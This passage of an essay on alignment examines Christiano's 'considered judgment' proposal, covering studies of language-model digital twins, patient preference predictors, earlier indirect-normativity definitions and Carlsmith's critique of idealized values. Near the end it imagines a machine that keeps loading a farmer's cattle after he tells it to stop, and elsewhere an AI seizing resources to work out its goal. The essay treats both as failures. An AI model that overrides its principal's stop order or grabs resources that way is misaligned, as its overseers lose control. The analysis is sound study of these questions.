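Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging. Their demographic simulation agreed with the real person only 61% of the time, but with a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. The newer model may explain some of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. The questions may also explain some of it, because Park and colleagues predicted answers on subjects that the interviews and surveys had often touched on, while Peng and colleagues used many unfamiliar situations. A machine with new decisions to make would often have to predict answers about unfamiliar situations too.

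### Newer twins

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that was not designed for this purpose. For each of 500 participants, they used up to several hundred of the person's answers to predict 183 others. Over more than 2.1 million simulated answers, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590.

That correlation is three times as high as the one Peng and colleagues found, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The held-out questions came from the same survey as the information about the person, and answers about someone's job, household and finances can be closely related. Adding more information kept improving the predictions, but by less and less. Predictions were also more accurate with a full record of past answers than with a written summary of the person, which supports Christiano's choice of a log as the basis for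 prediction.

Other work from 2026 repeats the warning about averages. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether twins could reduce the number of people researchers need to survey. They reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from Twin-2K-500 and added one about how members of each US political party think the other party sees them.

The twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and more personal information improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the need for human answers. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers among all the participants wouldn't change the average. The answers would still describe the population correctly even though the farmer had been assigned someone else's.

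*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, or to the models' own default predictions, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

The training that turns a predictor into a chatbot may add to the problem. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work on Psych-201, a large collection of data from psychology experiments, in which Binz and others found that this training made models from several families behave less like people. Asking a chatbot to adopt a persona didn't improve its predictions of individuals. A raw predictor may therefore be a better starting point for J than a chatbot built from it.

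All these twins predicted ordinary survey answers and choices. Even the benchmark came from people answering the same questions a second time, not from two weeks of reflection. A better score shows that a model can reproduce what someone says when asked, including opinions they would drop after thinking for an afternoon.

### Choices for patients

When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask relatives to predict what the patient would have wanted. Bioethicists have proposed patient preference predictors, statistical models that would estimate the patient's choice from facts about them. The accuracy of a prediction doesn't settle whether it has the authority of a real choice.

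Accuracy is hard to check, because nobody can ask the patient at the time. Researchers can instead ask people who are still well to imagine the situation, and compare their answers with the model's prediction and a relative's guess. This comparison is structured like Christiano's test, with the relative in place of the hurried human. But a quick answer about an imagined illness may differ from what the person would decide after thinking it over, or once they were ill.

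People's choices about other patients are easier to study. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) modeled how individuals decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, using one dataset with 15 participants and another with 40. Participants saw four or five facts about each patient, such as their number of dependents and the years of life they would gain. The researchers trained a separate model for each participant on 70% of their choices and tested it on the rest.

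The models predicted about 90% of the choices in both datasets. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weighted score for each patient, did almost as well, with 90% and 89%. The task didn't need a language model, because every question had the same format and the models had seen the same person answer many others like it. J would rarely have so many of a person's answers to such similar questions.

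The models also show how people simplify their choices. One participant treated any number of dependents above zero as nearly the same, and considered the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. An accurate model has to reproduce these shortcuts. But after three days of reflection, the participant might decide that a patient with four dependents has a much stronger claim than a patient with one. A model that correctly predicted the quick choice would then be wrong about the considered one.

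### What a direct test would take

To run Christiano's test on considered judgment, researchers would need people to spend days on each decision. If they collected 100 decisions at three days each, or 300 person-days, and the machine predicted 75 of the outcomes correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. Narrowing that range to within three points of the estimate would require about 800 decisions, or 2,400 person-days.

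Comparing the machine with a hurried human on the same decisions is more efficient, because only the cases where exactly one of them is right affect the result. Suppose there are 30 such cases among the 100, and the machine is right in 20 of them. The machine then leads by ten percentage points, but a fair coin flipped 30 times would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

Researchers would also want to know how often people reach the same conclusion when they deliberate twice. People may forget a survey answer within two weeks, but hardly anyone would forget spending three days on a single decision. People would start the second deliberation from their first conclusion, so comparing the two answers would probably overstate how consistent they are.

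The people would also need J's help while they deliberate. Researchers would then have to separate accurate prediction from influence, which the forecasting experiment with Van Nostrand couldn't do.

Evans and colleagues suggest recording the steps people take, such as their web searches, to get more data from each deliberation. This fits Christiano's idea of training a weaker predictor on steps instead of finished answers. Three days of work might then supply hundreds of predictions to score instead of one, although a predictor could get nearly every search right and still predict the wrong conclusion.

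## Whether the predicted judgment is what the person values

Suppose Predict passed that test perfectly, so that J always returned what the farmer would have written after his days of work. The machine would then do what he would tell it to. He might still be wrong to want that, because his judgment may be poor or reflection may be unable to settle his values.

### The four-year-old

Christiano raises the problem himself in *Implementing our considered judgment*. If a four-year-old had a few days and access to J to answer a question about political economy, the answer would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He says his own judgment would also be no better than his first reaction if he had seconds instead of days. An adult looking back at the child's attempt might say that the process was fine but the child wasn't smart enough. A wiser version of the farmer might say the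 same about the farmer's attempt.

Christiano replies that there may be a threshold above which a person could use J to make up for most of what they lack. He calls this property universality and thinks there is a good chance that adults have it. A four-year-old doesn't know to ask "How should I approach this question?", while an adult does, and has time in a few days to take in the answer.

The claim is plausible for mathematics. Suppose a chess position leaves each side only one legal move at every turn, for 80 turns, until checkmate. To find out who wins, the person only has to ask J about the next position and copy the reply. A child who reverses the reply 5% of the time will be right about the first position with probability (1 + 0.9^80)/2, or about 50.01%, which is barely better than guessing. If the child did each step nine times and took the majority answer, the error rate per step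 would fall to about 0.003%, and the final answer would be right 99.7% of the time.

The child doesn't need to become much better at chess, only to learn that steps need checking. Repetition won't correct a shared blind spot, such as a misunderstanding of how knights move, but an adult would think to look up the rules.

Values are harder to check. When the farmer asks whether to sell his grandfather's field, J can help him with the taxes and the soil, but he still has to decide how much his grandfather's work matters compared with, say, his daughter's education. If he considers this nine times and always reaches the same conclusion, he learns that his view is stable, but not that it is right.

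The four-year-old's mistakes about values also differ from mistakes about chess. A child who wants sweets for every meal may hear from J that they cause toothache and still want them. Adults disagree partly because they have come to care about things a four-year-old doesn't care about, such as being healthy at forty. A threshold for values would require that the farmer has no comparable changes ahead of him. The chess example gives no reason to think he has none, and people often come to care about new things when they have children or fall seriously ill.

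In Christiano's favor, an adult can suspect that he is missing something. The farmer might lease out the field for ten years instead of selling it because he isn't sure what he will care about by then, which most four-year-olds wouldn't think to do. Knowing when to postpone a decision may help with values in some of the ways that checking helps in chess, but it doesn't help with decisions that can't wait.

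Christiano also makes a weaker claim. If there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will fail too, but he still thinks adults' considered judgment is likely to be much wiser than their current judgment. That is enough to justify using J in place of the farmer's hurried decisions, but it is a weaker basis for designing a successor machine, where mistakes may be permanent.

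### The 2012 definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal for an AI so precisely that a program could in principle calculate it. In this earlier definition, the person has almost unlimited time.

The definition starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, fitted to brain scans. It places this simulated person in an environment with an infinitely powerful computer. They can think for as long as they like, create companions, and simulate civilizations to advise them. They can also work out what the real AI is doing. At the end they output a number, the utility U, and the AI acts to make U as high as it can.

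The AI doesn't have to run this simulation, which nobody could do. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to calculate exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that about one in 9 × 10^29 of those numbers is prime. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about U similarly. It might not know what the simulated person would conclude after a thousand years, but it could be confident that they wouldn't approve of torture.

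The AI would also account for its uncertainty. Suppose U lies between 0 and 1, and the AI estimates that one plan has a 60% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.1. That plan's expected score is 0.58, so the AI would instead choose a plan that is certain to score 0.6.

Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

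### Objections to the 2012 definition

Readers discussed the post at length on LessWrong, an online forum, and several of their objections also apply to considered judgment.

One objection was that the simulated person needs a minimum level of ability. A village fool would fail, and it isn't clear how anyone can be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. This is the same as the four-year-old problem, and the later version doesn't avoid it. J makes each task easier by answering sub-questions, but the person has only days, rather than centuries, to understand the replies.

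Another concern was how isolation would affect a person's values. A commenter imagined being locked in a box for life to answer one moral question. He thought that after ten years he might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with.

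This reply led to further worries. A person who controls everything around them might put off the task forever, or find a way to feel constant pleasure and lose interest in everything else. Their early choices about their surroundings could change them before they make later ones. They would also have to organize a whole society and keep its values from drifting, which one commenter thought far too hard for one person.

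Considered judgment largely avoids this, because the farmer never leaves his ordinary life for more than a few days, and in the definition he starts every question as the same person. But ordinary life also influences people. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's basic norms leave much of their moral views undetermined, and that their surroundings, especially the status games they take part in, determine much of what remains. If the farmer's neighbors admire men who never sell land, he may write "keep" partly to impress them. Christiano's definition holds his surroundings fixed, so the same pressure could affect every answer.

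Christiano pointed out that the simulated person would soon realize they were hypothetical, since nobody in the real world has an infinitely powerful computer. They might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter added that if people's values are largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve themselves instead of the real people who built it.

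The farmer is real when the machine consults him, so he has no reason to favor a simulated world. A milder form of the problem remains, because the machine acts on its prediction even then. He knows that what he writes will affect only later predictions, and people may decide differently when little seems to depend on their decision.

The most technical objection was that an AI might be unable to reason about the definition. Suppose someone replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from them, and adds an instruction to recover the scans by trying every possibility. The definition still specifies the same person and the same U, so torture is still bad according to U. But an AI that can't recover the scans from the hash can't learn from the definition that U counts torture as bad. So an AI as capable as we are might not be able to draw every conclusion about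 U that we can.

The reply was that the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask people directly. The critic doubted that an AI with limited computing power could form a usable model of a person, and wondered what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. Others worried that the AI might do great damage before it understood its goal, for example by seizing resources to work out what U is.

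Considered judgment does much better here because Predict learns from the person's actual answers instead of reasoning about a formal definition. However, the person has to keep supplying those answers.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in the brain model is also an ethical decision. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the ability to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. The length of the simulation is also an ethical decision, and few people have useful intuitions about how many centuries are best.

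Using a real person removes the need to model hunger, but someone still has to decide whether the farmer gets three days or three weeks to think, and whether he may talk to his daughter. If he would keep the field after three days but sell it after three weeks, whoever sets the time limit in effect decides what he values.

### The 2021 definition

Christiano changed the definition again in 2021, while working on how to get AI systems to report what they know. His main concern about the 2012 version was that an AI could become able to acquire power before it could draw useful conclusions about such an abstract definition. He was also worried, to a lesser extent, that the hypothetical people in it lived so differently from real people that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

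The new definition relies on people who live in possible futures of the real world and whose AI protects them while they think. A person today can delegate the judgment to someone in such a future, who can delegate it to someone in a later one, and so on. The AI then needs to make only fairly easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any AI capable of seeking power should be able to make. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were hypothetical, because they would be just like the people who end up existing.

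A critic asked how the last person in this chain, who would be occupied with their own life, could advise the first. If the AI copied the last person and explained the situation, the copy would know it wasn't in the real world. Christiano answered that each person would say only what they wanted for their own future.

This works only if people report problems honestly. Suppose someone in a possible future discovers that things went badly wrong twenty years earlier. If they say so, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they have a strong reason to claim that all is well. Christiano acknowledged that it wasn't clear how to handle this, but he thought many other ways of defining values have the same problem in a worse form.

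The farmer in a consultation doesn't face this conflict, because his existence doesn't depend on his answer. In this respect, the mid-2010s version is better than the versions before and after it. However, it isn't meant to define utility for whole futures, and a few days' work may not be enough to judge one.

### Which reflection counts

All three definitions draw on the idea that a person's values are what they would endorse after suitable reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea, which he calls idealizing subjectivism, in *On the limits of idealized values*. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would have a favorable attitude toward it after some process that improves their judgment. The word "because" rules out the view that reflection merely helps people discover values that exist independently of them.

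The idea is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what to value, even if the universe contains no moral facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. If he knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. In another, Ernesto can't bring himself to cut off his trapped hand, though he will die if he doesn't. If he could think calmly, he would want himself to do it.

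Alfred's mistake is easy to describe because his goal stays the same while his information improves. The farmer's false belief about taxes is similar. But Carlsmith thinks people have many desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict. When people reflect, they have to decide which of these prevail, and they may decide differently depending on how they reflect. If people instead resembled a machine with "maximize paperclips" written in its program, reflection would only have to correct factual mistakes, since anyone could improve the machine's knowledge and check that its goal hadn't changed.

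He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or logical errors. Someone who has read it will say it opened their eyes, though someone who hasn't may call it brainwashing. If the altruist's values are whatever they would endorse after reflection, those values depend on whether the reflection includes reading the novel.

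Giving the predicted person complete information may not settle what the actual person values either. Carlsmith imagines that a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light off one another in complex patterns. It can't explain why in terms he understands, but insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether this being sees something precious that he has missed or has become alien to him. Even if it knows everything, another version that learned the same facts in a different order might have reached a different view.

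Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right kind of reflection, and finds problems with each:

- One could look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it. But features such as calmness, empathy and simplicity already reflect judgments about what matters.
- One could use the procedure the person now prefers. But they may be torn between several, and this leaves no room for them to be wrong about which one to use.
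- One could use the procedure they would prefer after ideal reflection. But this is circular, since it doesn't say which reflection is ideal.

Requiring a procedure to approve of itself doesn't help much because, as Carlsmith argues, this requirement is too easy to meet. Someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to value paperclips.

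Christiano lets the person use J to check each step, including the choice of method. Carlsmith describes a similar arrangement, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and another ten copies approve every step. He finds it hard to say why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another level of checking above them. The condition J = R[J] stops this regress because J is also used to answer questions about the checks. But this means J is used to approve J, and the equation doesn't determine which of its several solutions the farmer should trust.

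A reasonable reply is that the different kinds of reflection may mostly agree. Carlsmith notes that none of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely call those mistakes. Suppose the farmer reflects alone, with his daughter, with a priest or with an accountant. If he rejects burning down his barn every time, the machine can rely on that judgment. If he sells the field in two cases and keeps it in the other two, the disagreement is a good reason to ask him.

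How much disagreement is tolerable depends on what the machine does with the answers. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that maximizing a reasonable approximation of the right utility function can lead to a very different world from maximizing the right one. This is a greater danger for the 2012 definition, where the AI searches for whatever makes U highest. A machine that queries J about one field at a time has fewer chances to turn a small error into a large one, unless someone uses J to search for the best possible plan.

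### Why idealize at all

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why the views people would hold under ideal conditions should matter more than those they hold now. For many questions, the reason is obvious. To find out the time, we trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch because their answer is more likely to match the actual time, which doesn't depend on what they say.

Idealizing subjectivists can't give this reason, because on their view a calm and well-informed person's attitudes make something valuable, and there is no independent truth about values for that person to detect. This leaves it unclear why calmness and information should count in someone's favor. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can easily explain why, but the explanation relies on those facts, so the definition is no longer needed.

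The best reply is that people already prefer their own calm and informed judgments. The farmer regrets decisions he made in anger, and would want to know if a salesman had lied to him. The idealization applies his own standards, which don't need to match anything outside him. This seems right for ordinary cases, but it has the same problem as relying on existing preferences, because his standards may conflict or fail to cover some cases. For example, he has probably never formed a view about whether to trust a version of himself who has consulted J a million times.

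Some people object to defining what a person values as the output of any such procedure, because we can already describe ways it might go wrong. For example, the people reflecting might give in to social pressure from one another or gradually become twisted. If we can recognize those outcomes as failures, we must be judging them by some standard other than the procedure's output.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't really work as a definition, but called it a useful heuristic. He thinks it helps most when people are too busy preventing a catastrophe, or competing with one another, to work out what is good. They can then imagine a version of themselves without those problems and trust it to choose the next improvement. He prefers small steps, with each version of the person approving the next.

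He also accepts that even simple steps involve value judgments. The first changes to how a group makes decisions can shift power from some members to others, and he thinks something similar can happen between one person's conflicting desires. The hard questions about which idealization is best return after a few steps have dealt with the most urgent problems.

This makes the proposal less ambitious and easier to defend. The farmer only needs good reason to trust J more than his present self on a particular question, and J doesn't have to define what he values.

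### Values that people make by choosing

Carlsmith thinks an idealized self has authority only if the person chooses to grant it. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and the process that produced it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

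Carlsmith suggests that people partly create their values by choosing. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, he contrasts a passive approach to ethics, in which people try to match an existing standard, with an active one, in which some choices set the standard. If everyone, including the ideal self, only tries to match what the ideal self would choose, nobody ever makes the choice.

Christiano has also doubted that people have fixed preferences that could be extracted. In a discussion of how to infer values from behavior, he suggested that a person might consist of interacting processes with different preferences. What a person wants may depend on the options they face, and their views about their own desires may depend on the path their reflection takes.

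Suppose the farmer's reasons for selling and keeping the field are so balanced that after three days of thought he would answer "sell" half the time and "keep" the other half. Predict samples its output, so even a perfect version would give each answer half the time, and the machine might sell the field because of a random draw. If he had spent the three days himself, he would have committed to one course by the end. He might then have become the kind of farmer who keeps his family's land, planted an orchard, and been glad of his choice for the rest of his life.

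If part of the value of the decision comes from his making it, the machine doesn't preserve that part by matching the odds. When he decides in person, he makes a commitment and knows his reasons for it, whereas with the machine he learns that his field is gone. One reply is that the machine leaves him no worse off than chance would, since the outcome would have been just as unpredictable if he had decided in person, but this is true only of the odds.

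A better reply is that considered judgment can include the answer "I want to decide this one myself." The farmer can write this in a consultation about his grandfather's field, just as he can tell the machine to have the soil tested. J would then return the same answer for similar questions, and the machine would leave those decisions to him. Deciding for himself takes time, so he could do it for only a few decisions. The reply also doesn't help with a choice so unlike earlier ones that neither his own judgment nor J's output would indicate beforehand that making it would change him.

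### Predicted choices and real ones

A related argument in medical ethics applies even when the prediction is certain. Suppose a patient preference predictor correctly predicts that an unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator. Some bioethicists object that following the prediction doesn't respect his autonomy the way following an actual refusal would, because he never exercised his judgment. Similarly, a neighbor who knows how the farmer will vote still has no right to fill in his ballot.

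Defenders of these predictors can reply that the patient can't choose, so the only alternative is somebody else's guess, which may be less accurate. This reply is strong for an unconscious patient but much weaker for the farmer, who may be available to ask.

The farmer could instead reply that he chose to use the machine. People who authorize others to act for them, for example by granting power of attorney, don't have to approve each decision for it to count as theirs. This reply fits Carlsmith's view that the authority of an idealized self comes from the person who defers to it. It works only if the farmer understands roughly what he has delegated and can take it back.

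When he takes back the machine's authority, his present wishes can conflict with his considered judgment. Suppose he sees the machine loading his cattle onto a truck and tells it to stop. J correctly predicts that if he thought about it for three days, he would want it to continue. A machine that follows only J would keep loading, perhaps for good reasons. But its authority over his cattle comes only from him, and he is now withdrawing it.

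He could try to prevent this by writing, in a consultation, that the machine must always stop when he tells it to. With a perfect predictor, J would return that answer whenever the question came up, and the machine would stop. With any real predictor, J could be wrong about this instruction too, when he needs to stop the machine because J is wrong about something else. He would be safer with a switch that works without consulting J.
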